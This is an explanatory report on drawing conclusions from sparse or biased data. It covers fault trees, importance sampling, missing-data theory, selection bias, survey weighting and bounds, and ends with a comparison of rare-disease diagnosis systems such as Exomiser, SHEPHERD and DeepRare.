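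The formula is reliable only if the deceleration stays the same, and on ice it does not. Pfister and Bühlmann make a similar contrast. An engineer can measure gravity in a laboratory and use it to calculate the energy for a rocket launch. But a doctor cannot use a drug trial in adults to determine how the drug will affect infants, because nobody fully understands the mechanism.

### New combinations of familiar parts

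Sometimes each part of a condition has been observed, but the combination has not. Engineers may have tested a machine in extreme heat and under heavy load, but never both at once. Let h and w be the amounts by which heat and load exceed their normal levels. A term k × h × w is zero in every test, because at least one of h and w is zero each time. Therefore k cannot be estimated from the average results, and an engineer who adds the separate effects assumes that k is zero. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies how to predict such combinations from data in which only one factor varied at a time. Its models, like engression's, put the noise inside the nonlinear functions, so it uses whole distributions of outcomes instead of averages.

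*Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) describes a system that recognises animals without any training images of them. It relies instead on an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes, such as shape and colour, with different animals. The system can learn to recognise these attributes from pictures of other things. Given a new picture, it estimates which attributes are present and looks for the animal whose description in the table fits.

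Suppose a system gives a picture a 90% chance of showing stripes and an 80% chance of showing hooves. Treating these as independent, the score for a zebra, which has both, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A tiger, which has stripes but no hooves, scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and a horse, which has hooves but no stripes, scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The system can therefore choose "zebra" even if it saw no zebras in training.

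This works only if the stripe detector, which may have learned from tigers, also recognises stripes on a zebra. The system cannot distinguish two animals with identical descriptions. The table also does not show how common zebras are, so estimating that still requires records.

### Fault trees

A fault tree combines the probabilities of familiar component failures to estimate the probability of a system failure that may never have happened. Engineers start with the system failure and work backwards through its possible causes until they reach events whose probabilities they know. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own. If the causes are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of their probabilities, and at an OR gate it is approximately their sum when they are small.

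Suppose a reactor loses its cooling only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump fails once in 1,000 starts. If the failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a batch of bad oil. The tree needs an OR gate, because the cooling can fail in two ways:

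- The shared cause disables both pumps, with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.
- Both pumps fail separately, with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081.

The total is about 0.0001008, or roughly one in 10,000, a hundred times the first estimate. Adding a third pump would reduce the estimate that assumes independence to one in a billion, but the more realistic figure would hardly change if the shared cause disabled all three.

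Records of single pumps cannot show what fraction of failures have a shared cause. By the rule of three, it would take three million starts without a double failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Engineers therefore often have to estimate the fraction from the design and from experience with similar equipment. If they leave out a cause, the effect is the same as giving it a probability of zero. This matters especially in fields such as nuclear power, where fault trees are a standard way to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to count.

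### Importance sampling

A *simulator* is a program that generates conditions and their consequences from equations, rules or a learned model. Driving simulators and climate-model ensembles are examples. If a simulator generates each condition as often as it occurs in the world, rare failures will also be rare in the simulation, so estimating their probability may take millions of runs.

Importance sampling avoids this by simulating dangerous conditions more often and then correcting for it. Let q(x) be the probability of meeting condition x in use, as before, and r(x) the probability with which the simulator generates it. After n runs, the estimated probability of a failure is

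(1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × q(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 if it does not. A condition that appears 5,000 times too often gets a weight of 1/5,000, so on average the distortion cancels.

Suppose a valve sticks in one reactor start in 10,000, and the reactor overheats only if the valve sticks. Engineers make it stick in half of 1,000 simulated starts, and the reactor overheats in 100 of those 500 runs. Each of the 100 runs gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated probability of overheating is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, or one start in 50,000. If the valve stuck only at its natural rate, it would take about five million simulated starts to produce 100 cases of overheating.

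The engineers had to know in advance that the valve sticks once in 10,000 starts. If the real figure is once in 1,000, their estimate is ten times too low, and the simulation will not reveal the error. King and Zeng's correction for collecting too many wars also requires knowing the true rate in advance. The simulator must also generate every condition that can cause the failure. If a blocked pipe can also make the reactor overheat but r gives it a probability of zero, the estimate omits that risk.

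### When the frequency is unknown

For a condition that has never occurred, there may be no defensible q. A simulation can still show what would happen if the condition arose. The probability of harm from it is

Pr(condition) × Pr(harm, given the condition),

and the simulation supplies only the second factor. Suppose a new valve design could jam in a way that no valve has before, and simulations show that the reactor would overheat in 20% of such cases. If the jam happens once in 1,000 starts, it causes overheating once in 5,000. If it happens once in a million, it causes overheating once in five million. More simulations will make the 20% more precise but cannot narrow this thousandfold range.

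The missing frequency may come from a fault tree, if there are records of the parts, or from experts' judgement. If the condition is an unusually large value of something that engineers already measure, extreme value theory offers another route. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review its use in machine learning. Under fairly weak conditions, once a quantity has exceeded a high threshold u, the probability that it also exceeds some higher value x is approximately

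(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Here σ sets the scale, and γ determines how quickly large values become rare. For γ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−(x − u)/σ). Suppose the heaviest daily load on a bridge exceeds u on 1% of days. If γ is 0.2, engineers should expect a load at least 5σ above u about every nine years. If γ is zero, they should expect one about every 41 years. If γ is −0.2, such a load is impossible. The engineers have to estimate γ from the few days above u, so they may not be able to tell which case applies.

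Engelke and colleagues assume that future extremes come from the same distribution as the recorded values. In this report's terms, those extremes lie within the support but beyond the range of the sample. The method can therefore handle a lorry heavier than any on record, but not a ship hitting the bridge.

Engineers can sometimes act without knowing how often a failure occurs. If the simulation shows that a jammed valve would destroy the reactor and that a cheap relief valve would prevent the destruction, they may install one. When protection is expensive, they need at least a rough estimate of the failure's frequency to decide whether the protection is worth the cost.

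### How simulator errors reach the learned system

A learning algorithm treats simulated outcomes as if they were observations. At any condition x, its error in the real world is at most

|model − simulator| + |simulator − reality|.

More simulated runs can reduce the model's error relative to the simulator, but not the simulator's error relative to reality. A test in the same simulator measures only the first error, so a model can score perfectly on it and still predict real outcomes incorrectly.

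Suppose a simulator assumes the deceleration of a dry road, so a car at 100 km/h stops in 56 metres. A driving system trained in this simulator learns to start braking 60 metres from an obstacle and never collides. On a wet road that allows only two-thirds of that deceleration, the car needs 84 metres and hits the obstacle every time. Developers can vary the deceleration during training, but this prepares the system for the wet road only if their range includes the wet road's actual value.

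A model trained on simulated cases also reproduces their errors in frequency. If developers put a rare fault into half of the cases, the model will overestimate the fault's probability, just as it would after training on copied rare cases. Correcting the estimate requires the fault's real frequency, which the simulator cannot supply.

Comparing the simulator with real records can expose its mistakes only in conditions those records cover. Two simulators may match every test on dry roads and still make different predictions for wet ones, just as the two functions agreed up to x = 1. A system trained in either simulator will learn that simulator's predictions for wet roads.

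## When a biased source can support a conclusion

Skewed data contain at least occasional records of every group, so they can still support some conclusions. Sheth and Thirunarayan proposed formally describing the bias to determine which ones. Statisticians have been developing such descriptions since the 1970s. All of them require some knowledge of how people came to be in the dataset, which the dataset alone rarely provides.

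### Why values are missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate them with a school that has recorded every student's age and gender but is missing some weights.

- Weights are *missing completely at random* if students accidentally lose their questionnaires.
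- They are *missing at random* if older teenagers rebel and withhold their weight, but obese teenagers do so no more often than others of the same age.
- They are *missing not at random* if obese students are embarrassed and withhold their weight more often.

Suppose the school has 500 younger students, of whom 10% are obese, and 500 older ones, of whom 20% are obese. The true rate is 15%. An analyst can estimate it from all the students who answered, or can calculate the rate in each age group and average the two, weighted by the group sizes in the school register.

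| Who reveals their weight | Obesity rate among those who answer | Rate after adjusting for age |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all students, by chance | 15% | 15% |
| 90% of younger and 30% of older students | 12.5% | 15% |
| 40% of obese students and 80% of the others | 8.1% | 8.2% |

The adjustment works perfectly when age explains the missing answers and hardly at all when obesity does. We can't tell from the records which is the case. In the last row, 20 of the 380 younger students who answer are obese, as are 40 of the 360 older ones. A school with obesity rates of 5% among younger students and 11% among older ones, where students lost their questionnaires by accident, could produce the same records.

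Some assumptions about missing data have testable consequences, as Mohan and Pearl show. If age is the only cause of the missing weights, boys and girls of the same age should withhold their weight equally often, and the school can check this. But to find out whether obese students withhold their weight more often, the school would have to weigh the students who didn't answer.

Rubin's theorem covers methods based on likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each candidate model. An analyst who uses them can ignore the cause of the gaps if the data are missing at random and the quantities that govern the gaps are distinct from those of interest. In the school example, the analyst must still account for age. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the term has two meanings in the literature. Rubin's definition requires the condition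 to hold only for the pattern of gaps that occurred, while most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. Two statisticians disagreed in published letters about whether a dataset with no gaps counts as missing at random.

### How a slight skew can outweigh a large sample

Rubin's categories don't show how large the error will be when data are missing not at random. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a simple average:

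error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The error is the average answer among recorded people minus the average answer in the whole population. Here f is the fraction of the population recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes that person. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any dataset in which the recorded answers are accurate.

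Suppose a survey reaches 1% of voters, who are evenly divided between two candidates, so that σ is 0.5. Even if the correlation ρ is only 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. This correlation arises if 1.05% of one candidate's supporters respond and 0.95% of the other's do.

The *effective sample size* is the size of a simple random sample that would give the same error as the skewed sample. It is at most about

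f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²,

which is about 400 in this example. The United States had about 231 million eligible voters in 2016, so a survey of 1% would have 2.3 million respondents. The usual formula would give it a margin of error of 0.06 points, about a fortieth of the actual error.

The formula for effective sample size uses the fraction of the population recorded, not the number of people recorded. If ρ were 0.05, data on half the eligible voters, about 115 million people, would be as informative as at most 400 random respondents. Random sampling avoids this problem because it makes ρ shrink as the population grows, typically to around 0.00007 in a population of 231 million.

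Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, because it has no data on the people who weren't recorded. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about a global survey that recruited its respondents through Facebook. After an election, however, analysts can calculate ρ using the official result.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) did this for the 2024 US presidential election. The pollsters had matched the survey's 60,000 respondents to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. For support for Donald Trump, ρ averaged −0.0044 across the states, or −0.0030 after an adjustment for turnout. Meng had found about −0.0045 for the 2016 election. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth about 19 randomly sampled ones, hardly more than the 88 in Wyoming, who were worth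 17.

Chooi then used the average ρ from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates for each state. This outside knowledge reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 5. But Chooi ran the test after the election, and the correction worked because ρ had changed little in eight years, whereas the party skew among users of X reversed in two years.

### Which relationships a biased dataset can reveal

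Meng's formula concerns averages, but an analyst may want to know how one thing depends on another, such as how earnings differ between people who took a training course and people who didn't. The analyst can sometimes answer such a question correctly from a biased dataset, even when the dataset's averages are wrong.

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, represent selection bias with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They add a node S for entry into the dataset, with an arrow to it from everything that directly affects whether the dataset includes a person. They call a quantity *recoverable* if the assumptions in the graph allow an analyst to compute it correctly from the selected data, and they prove that the probability of an outcome y given x is recoverable if and only if the graph implies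 that S is independent of y once x is known.

In a recoverable case, one arrow runs from training to earnings and another from training to S. This would happen if the training centre pressed its former trainees to answer a survey. Trainees would be over-represented, but those who answered would be typical of trainees, so the survey would give an accurate picture of trainees' earnings.

In an unrecoverable case, the graph has arrows from training to earnings and from earnings to S, because people who earn more are more willing to report their earnings. Suppose 60 of 100 trainees have high earnings. If 60% of high earners and 20% of the others report, the dataset contains 36 high earners and 8 others, so 82% of the recorded trainees have high earnings. The records would look the same if 82% of all trainees had high earnings and everyone were equally likely to report, so collecting more records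 would not show which explanation is correct.

Even these data can support a comparison between trainees and untrained people. Suppose that 50% of untrained people have high earnings. Since high earners are three times as likely to report, the odds of high earnings are three times too high in both groups: 4.5 instead of 1.5 for trainees, and 3 instead of 1 for untrained people. The ratio between the two groups' odds is still 1.5, so the analyst can correctly conclude that trainees have better odds of high earnings, but not that 82% of them have high earnings. King and Zeng's method of keeping every war and only some of the peaceful records also relies on this ratio staying the same. If training also affected who reports, the odds could be wrong by different factors in the two groups, and the ratio could be wrong too.

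Selection can also distort the results when neither training nor earnings directly affects who answers the survey. Suppose young people are more likely to take the course and to answer the survey, while ambitious people are more likely to take the course and to earn well. Older trainees probably took the course out of ambition. The trainees who answer are mostly young, so they include too few ambitious people, and the survey understates trainees' earnings.

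Bareinboim and colleagues show that data from outside the survey can solve this problem. Let c be a characteristic, such as age, that makes selection independent of the outcome once both c and x are known. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the values of c. The first factor comes from the biased survey and the second from an unbiased source, such as the course's enrolment register. If 40% of young trainees and 70% of older ones have high earnings, and 80% of the trainees who answer are young, the survey gives 46%. If the register shows that only half of all trainees are young, the correct figure is 55%.

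Cortes and colleagues' correction for skew requires the probability of selection for each kind of case. The graph requires only the causes of selection, but an expert still has to supply them, and every missing arrow is a claim that one thing does not directly affect another. Bareinboim and colleagues concede that this requirement is demanding, and note that selection bias can rarely be detected from the data alone.

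Recent work extends these results. Randomly assigning people to training would not help if high earners were still more likely to report. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) provides a test for experiments with this problem. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) derives conditions for recovering a causal effect when the data have both selection bias and confounding, in which the supposed cause and its effect share another cause.

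*Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for recovering the average effect of a treatment in a whole population. The condition is that any two possible worlds that satisfy the analyst's assumptions but have different average effects must also produce different selected data. Assumptions about the shape of a distribution can satisfy this condition even when the causal graph alone does not, and even when selection excludes some people entirely. For example, suppose a clinic records only blood pressures above a cutoff, and a doctor knows that blood pressure follows a bell curve. The recorded part of the curve determines its centre and width, and therefore the unrecorded part. However, the clinic cannot check from its records whether the curve keeps its shape below the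 cutoff. Qiu and colleagues also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the treatment and the outcome.

### Reweighting to population totals

The most common correction for a skewed survey weights each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the school where age explained the gaps, older students were 50% of the register but 25% of respondents, so each gets a weight of 2. Younger students were the other 50% of the register but 75% of respondents, so each gets a weight of two-thirds. The weighted obesity rate is 15%, the correct figure.

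With many characteristics, a survey has too few people for this method. Ten characteristics with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which will have no respondents in an ordinary survey. Pollsters therefore often use raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each characteristic separately. Raking can miss differences that appear only in combinations of characteristics.

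Hartman and Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights*, applied raking to two state polls from October 2020. They weighted respondents so that each poll matched totals from a larger survey for age, gender, race, education, party and whether people were born-again Christians.

| Democratic lead, in percentage points | Michigan | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted poll | 7.25 | 0.65 |
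| Weighted poll | 4.57 | −0.37 |
| Election result | 2.78 | −1.35 |

Raking removed more than half the error in Michigan and about half in North Carolina. But the weighted estimates had standard errors of about 2.6 points, so two polls are weak evidence of how well raking works.

Weighting a sample to match population totals assumes that the members of each group who responded resemble those who didn't. The totals can't confirm this, so an expert has to judge which characteristics to weight on to make it true. Hartman and Huang recount that many polls in 2016 went wrong because their weights ignored education, or its interaction with race. Many pollsters then added education, but the national polls of 2020 were among the most biased in 40 years, probably because of differences the pollsters had not measured. Weighting on the wrong characteristics can even increase the bias.

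### Carrying a result to another population

A similar calculation can apply an experiment's result to a population in which nobody ran the experiment. Suppose a treatment raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points among young patients and by 5 points among old ones. The average benefit would be 17 points in a trial where 80% of patients are young, and 11 points in a town where 40% are young.

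This is correct if age is the only relevant difference between the trial and the town. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) gives a general method for deciding when such a transfer is valid and which measurements it requires. Its "selection diagrams" are causal graphs that mark where two populations may differ, whereas the node S in the 2014 paper marks entry into a dataset.

Experts must provide a graph that is valid for both populations. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) explains that they must also include every cause of the outcome whose distribution differs between the populations. The trial's data cannot show that patients in the town have, say, a genetic variant that no trial participant carried. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a range for the effect, instead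 of a single figure, for cases where outcomes may differ even after adjustment.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the missing people

An analyst who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can calculate what the data would support in the worst case. If a dataset covers a fraction r of the population and a fraction m of the people in it say yes, the yes-sayers in the dataset make up m × r of the population. The people outside it might all say no or all say yes, so the true share lies between

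m × r and m × r + (1 − r).

*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) develops this approach for many kinds of incomplete data. Suppose a dataset covers 60% of a population, and 70% of the people in it say yes. The true share is between 42% and 82%, so the analyst cannot conclude that a majority says yes. If the dataset covers 80%, the range is 56% to 76%, so a majority says yes however biased the selection was. When 70% of the people in the dataset say yes, coverage above about 71% is enough to guarantee a majority.

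These bounds still require accurate answers and a reliable figure for coverage. That figure usually has to come from another source, since a list of respondents doesn't show how many people are missing. But as Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out, the bounds don't require the untestable assumptions about missing people that a precise estimate generally would.

For most opinion polls, the bounds are too wide to be useful. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a national poll from the summer of 2024, in which 1,532 people responded out of more than 113,000 whom the pollsters tried to reach. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Trump to Biden. Dominitz and Manski calculate a total margin of error, which includes both sampling error and bias. It is the square root of the largest average squared error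 that the analyst's assumptions allow.

| Assumption about people who did not respond | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| They resemble those who responded | 54.4% | 1.3 points |
| None | 50.1% | 49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% prefer Trump | 50.1% | 19.7 points |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% | 5.1 points |

The same answers can therefore show a clear lead for Trump or no lead, depending on what the analyst assumes about the nearly 99% of people who did not answer. Dominitz and Manski also show that weighting by age, race or education does not narrow the bounds if nothing is known about these people's preferences.

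The justification for the range of 30% to 70% is a Pew Research Center poll in which about a third of voters identified with each party. That poll had a response rate of only 4%, so the outside knowledge may be skewed in the same way as the data it is supposed to correct.

The worst case is also much worse than what usually happens. Meng calculates that if a survey covers 1% of an evenly divided population, ρ cannot exceed about 0.1, which would mean an error of 50 points. The correlation in 2016 was about a twentieth of that. Analysts who consider only the worst case will reject many correct conclusions, but they need a reason to assume a smaller bias.

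### How strong a hidden bias would have to be

Sensitivity analysis measures how much hidden bias it would take to overturn a conclusion. Suppose 70% of the people in a dataset say yes. If people who say yes are k times as likely to be in the dataset as people who say no, the true odds of a yes are 70/30 divided by k. The majority disappears when k reaches 2.33.

Whether this is plausible depends on the source. The education gap in Reddit use that Pew found would produce a k of 2.33 only if opinions followed education very closely, though other differences might also raise k. If a dataset covers 80% of the population, k cannot exceed 1.83 even if everyone it leaves out says no, so Manski's bounds also support the majority.

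Hartman and Huang provide a version for weighted surveys. They compare the weights that a pollster used with the ideal weights, which would also account for an omitted characteristic. The resulting bias is

c × √(var(Y) × var(w) × R²/(1 − R²)).

Here var(Y) and var(w) are the variances of the answers and the weights, which the pollster can calculate. The pollster cannot observe R², the fraction of the variation in the ideal weights that is due to the error in the actual ones, or c, the correlation between that error and the answers. If either R² or c is zero, there is no bias, so a characteristic causes no bias if it affects who responds but is unrelated to how they vote.

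Hartman and Huang summarise the result as a robustness value, the level that R² and c² must both reach to change the conclusion. It was 0.11 for Joe Biden's lead in the Michigan poll and 0.01 for Trump's lead in North Carolina. In North Carolina, an error in the weights that explained just 1% of the variation in both the ideal weights and the answers would have changed the predicted winner. Both predictions were correct, so a low robustness value does not mean a conclusion is false.

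Sometimes the method can show that a specific bias doesn't change the conclusion. People who are interested in politics are more likely to answer polls, but pollsters rarely know what share of the population these people make up. Hartman and Huang therefore recalculated the Michigan result for every possible share, from 0% to 100%. Biden's lead barely changed, so not knowing the true share didn't matter in this poll.

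For characteristics that nobody measured, the analyst needs a benchmark for what counts as a strong bias. Hartman and Huang suggest leaving out a known characteristic, such as education, and calculating the resulting R² and c. An expert can then consider whether anything unmeasured is likely to matter as much as education. In an example in *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), an estimated effect would remain despite a hidden factor twice as influential as being female. This comparison is easier to understand than an abstract number, but the data cannot rule out a stronger hidden factor.

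The newest methods make the calculations easier. Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe a version that any reader can apply to a published study using only its estimate and confidence interval. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) covers outcomes that are recorded for only some people. Users must judge how well a hidden factor predicts the outcome, and how well it predicts whether the outcome is recorded. The paper converts the second judgment to a more familiar scale, but stresses that the method does not determine which values are plausible. According to *Challenges in Statistics*, making good use of some kinds of domain knowledge in these analyses is an open problem.

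## Experiments on rare diseases, obscure facts and rare model behaviour

Sheth and Thirunarayan proposed curated knowledge of rare cases as the remedy for sparse data. Rare diseases are a good way to test this proposal because specialists have described thousands of them in databases, and genetic tests can confirm many diagnoses. Researchers can therefore run the same program with and without a database and compare how many patients it diagnoses correctly.

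### How a program matches symptoms to diseases

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is a standard vocabulary of symptoms and other signs of disease. Each term has a code, such as HP:0002633 for vasculitis, and general terms branch into more specific ones. Curators describe a disease by listing the terms that apply to it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, report that the HPO has over 18,000 terms and more than 156,000 annotations for hereditary diseases. A curator can write an entry after reading about just five patients, and a program that consults the entry may then recognise the disease in a sixth without having trained on any of them.

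Many tools give a shared symptom more weight if few diseases cause it. A common measure, called information content, is −log₂ of the fraction of diseases that have the symptom. Suppose a database covers 8,000 diseases. If 2,000 of them cause seizures, seizures are worth 2 points, whereas a symptom of eight diseases is worth about 10. The branching structure also allows partial matches. If a patient has short fingers and a disease's entry lists short toes, the program finds the most specific term that covers both, perhaps "abnormal digits". If that term applies to 800 diseases, the match is worth 3.3 points. The program combines the scores for all the patient's symptoms and ranks the diseases.

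Exomiser, a tool that many diagnostic laboratories use, can also use the patient's DNA. Sequencing can yield hundreds of candidate variants, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*. Exomiser removes those that are too common in the general population to cause a rare disease, or that do not fit a plausible pattern of inheritance. It gives each remaining gene a variant score, which estimates how harmful the patient's variant is, and a symptom score, which measures how well the patient's symptoms match what researchers know about the gene. The symptom score can also draw on what a fault in the gene does in other species. Exomiser ranks the genes by a combination of the two scores.

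Some information is lost before the ranking starts, when a doctor's notes are converted into HPO terms. In a test on 366 records, physicians judged 58% of the results wrong when a language model did this unaided, and 13% when Zhao and colleagues' software did it. In one of the remaining errors, the software reduced "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" to hypoglycaemia and seizures, omitting "recurrent".

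### Exomiser against language models

A language model may have been trained on much of the medical literature, so it might not need a curated database. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2025) compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 patients from published reports, who had 378 genetic diseases between them. Every program received the patients' symptoms but no genetic data.

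Exomiser ranked the correct disease first for 35.5% of patients, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Exomiser included the correct disease in its top ten for 58.5% of patients, and o1-preview for 36.8%. Models built for medicine did worse than the general ones. Most earlier studies had relied on people to decide whether an answer was right, and in one study two judges agreed on only 66% of the scores. Reese and colleagues avoided this by having software match each answer to a standard list of diseases.

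The comparison probably favours Exomiser somewhat. The language models received lists of HPO terms, which is Exomiser's normal input, instead of a doctor's full account of the patient. Several of Exomiser's developers also co-wrote the paper. The models are now about two years old, so the result doesn't show that a curated database would beat current ones.

Genetic data can matter more than the choice of program. Zhao and colleagues tested their system on 168 patients at a Shanghai hospital, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% with symptoms alone to 69.1% when DNA was added. Much of the difficulty in diagnosing these patients therefore came from missing information about the patients themselves, which no database of diseases can supply.

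### Training on simulated patients

The symptom score described above uses a fixed formula. A neural network might learn to weigh symptoms better, but the usual methods need thousands of patients per disease, and most rare diseases have far fewer. Zitnik Lab's *Few shot learning for rare disease diagnosis* (2025) presents SHEPHERD, which makes up for the missing patients with two kinds of expert knowledge. The first is a knowledge graph with about 105,000 nodes, such as genes, symptoms and diseases, and 1.1 million links between them. The second is a simulator that generates artificial patients.

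*Simulation of undiagnosed patients with novel genetic conditions* describes the simulator, which produced 20 patients for each of 2,134 diseases, or 42,680 in total. Its developers compared 121 real patients with 2,420 simulated ones who had the same diseases. The real patients had 24.1 symptoms and 13.1 candidate genes on average, and the simulated ones had 21.6 and 13.9. These averages are close, but they don't show that the simulator combines symptoms realistically.

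SHEPHERD first learns to predict links in the graph. It then learns to represent each patient as a point close to the gene that caused their disease and far from irrelevant genes. This second step uses 1,577 real patients in addition to the simulated ones.

SHEPHERD was tested on 465 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whom ordinary clinics have failed to diagnose. These patients had 299 different diseases, and 83% of the diseases occurred in only one patient. When experts had narrowed the candidates to about 13 genes, SHEPHERD ranked the right gene first for 40% of patients and in the top five for 85%. With about 244 candidates from an automatic filter, it ranked the right gene first for 21% and in the top ten for 48%. Experts who followed its rankings of the short lists would examine 1,026 genes in total to find the right one for every patient, compared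 with 2,231 without guidance.

This is a good result for diseases with so few examples, but Exomiser's symptom-matching method did about as well and needs no simulated patients. On the long lists, experts using SHEPHERD would have to examine only 9.4% fewer genes than with Exomiser's method. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from the documented links between genes and symptoms, which both programs use, rather than from the neural network.

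SHEPHERD's simulated patients and its knowledge graph both draw on Orphanet, so they are not fully independent sources of knowledge. If Orphanet omits a symptom of a disease, the simulated patients are likely to lack it, and the graph may lack the link between the symptom and the disease.

### What happens without the knowledge source

Unlike the comparisons above, Zhao and colleagues' test of DeepRare removed the knowledge and left everything else the same. DeepRare is a system in which a language model can use more than 40 tools. It searches the web, medical literature and databases such as Orphanet, runs older diagnostic programs (including Exomiser when genetic data are available) and looks up similar patients in a bank of 67,795 cases. It then proposes diagnoses, searches for evidence about each one and starts again if it has ruled them all out.

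The table shows how often the correct disease came first when the system had only some of these resources. The input was symptoms alone. The language model was GPT-4o in the first four rows and DeepSeek-V3 in the last.

| Source of patients | Number | Model alone | With case bank | With other tools and self-checking | With everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hospital | 88 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
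| Publications (LIRICAL) | 370 | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| Case reports (RAMEDIS) | 624 | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| Publications (MME) | 40 | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| Shanghai hospital, only diseases absent from the case bank | 153 | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The full system did best in every row, with an advantage of 7 to 70 percentage points over the model alone. The advantage was largest where the bank contained very similar patients. The last row is the closest to the situation Sheth and Thirunarayan had in mind, since the bank had no examples of these diseases. There the full system diagnosed 57 patients correctly, compared with 40 for the model alone. The case bank still helped because it contained patients with similar-looking diseases. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the curated databases, because Zhao and colleagues switched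 them on and off together with web search and self-checking.

Access to knowledge can also make a program less accurate. A simpler system that added retrieved text to DeepSeek-V3 was less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 alone on four of seven public datasets. On the RAMEDIS cases, accuracy fell from 40% to 29%. DeepRare was more accurate than DeepSeek-V3 alone on all seven. This may be partly because DeepRare uses another language model to discard irrelevant pages and cases before they reach the main model.

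Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare's average accuracy on these seven datasets is 57%, compared with 33% for the best rival, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This average counts the 40 MME patients as much as 2,283 patients in a British study. If every patient counts equally, the figures are about 44% and 28%, and DeepRare is still clearly ahead, but by 15 points instead of 24.

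DeepRare also did better than specialists on 163 patients from the Shanghai hospital. It ranked the correct disease first for 64.4% of them, while five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases averaged 54.6%. The physicians could use search engines but not AI, and like DeepRare they received only a list of HPO terms. In practice they would examine the patient and ask questions, so the test measures only part of their job.

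Other studies also find that retrieval helps. *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* builds a knowledge graph from 509 publications on genetic diseases that affect the face, which made every language model tested more accurate. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) compares two ways of training a model for diagnosis. Ordinary training on example cases often made the model worse on unfamiliar groups of patients, apparently because it memorised particular pairings of disease and symptom. Training the model to search for evidence generalised better, and the paper attributes the gains on rare diseases to retrieved cases with confirmed diagnoses.

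More facts would not have prevented most of DeepRare's errors. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which its top five diagnoses did not include the correct disease. It had given some symptoms the wrong weight in 41% of them and chosen a disease that closely resembles the correct one in 38.5%. Only 2.5% involved a factual error. A genetic test can often distinguish two diseases whose listed symptoms are nearly identical. Weighting errors may call for a different kind of expertise. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) aim to teach AI agents how experts reason.

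### Leaked answers and poorly studied diseases

A test can overstate a program's ability if the answers have leaked into its training data or the reference material it uses. The 5,213 patients in Reese and colleagues' comparison come from 726 publications. The language models' training data may have included some of these publications, and curators may have used them to write the entries that Exomiser relies on. Leakage could therefore have helped both the language models and Exomiser, and the comparison doesn't show which it helped more.

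DeepRare could also benefit from access to reports of the test patients. Zhao and colleagues removed exact matches to the test cases from the case bank, but two articles can describe the same patient in different words. Such duplicates could explain part of the improvement on the MME cases, where the case bank alone raised the number of correct diagnoses from 1 to 25 out of 40. A web search might also find the report from which a test case came.

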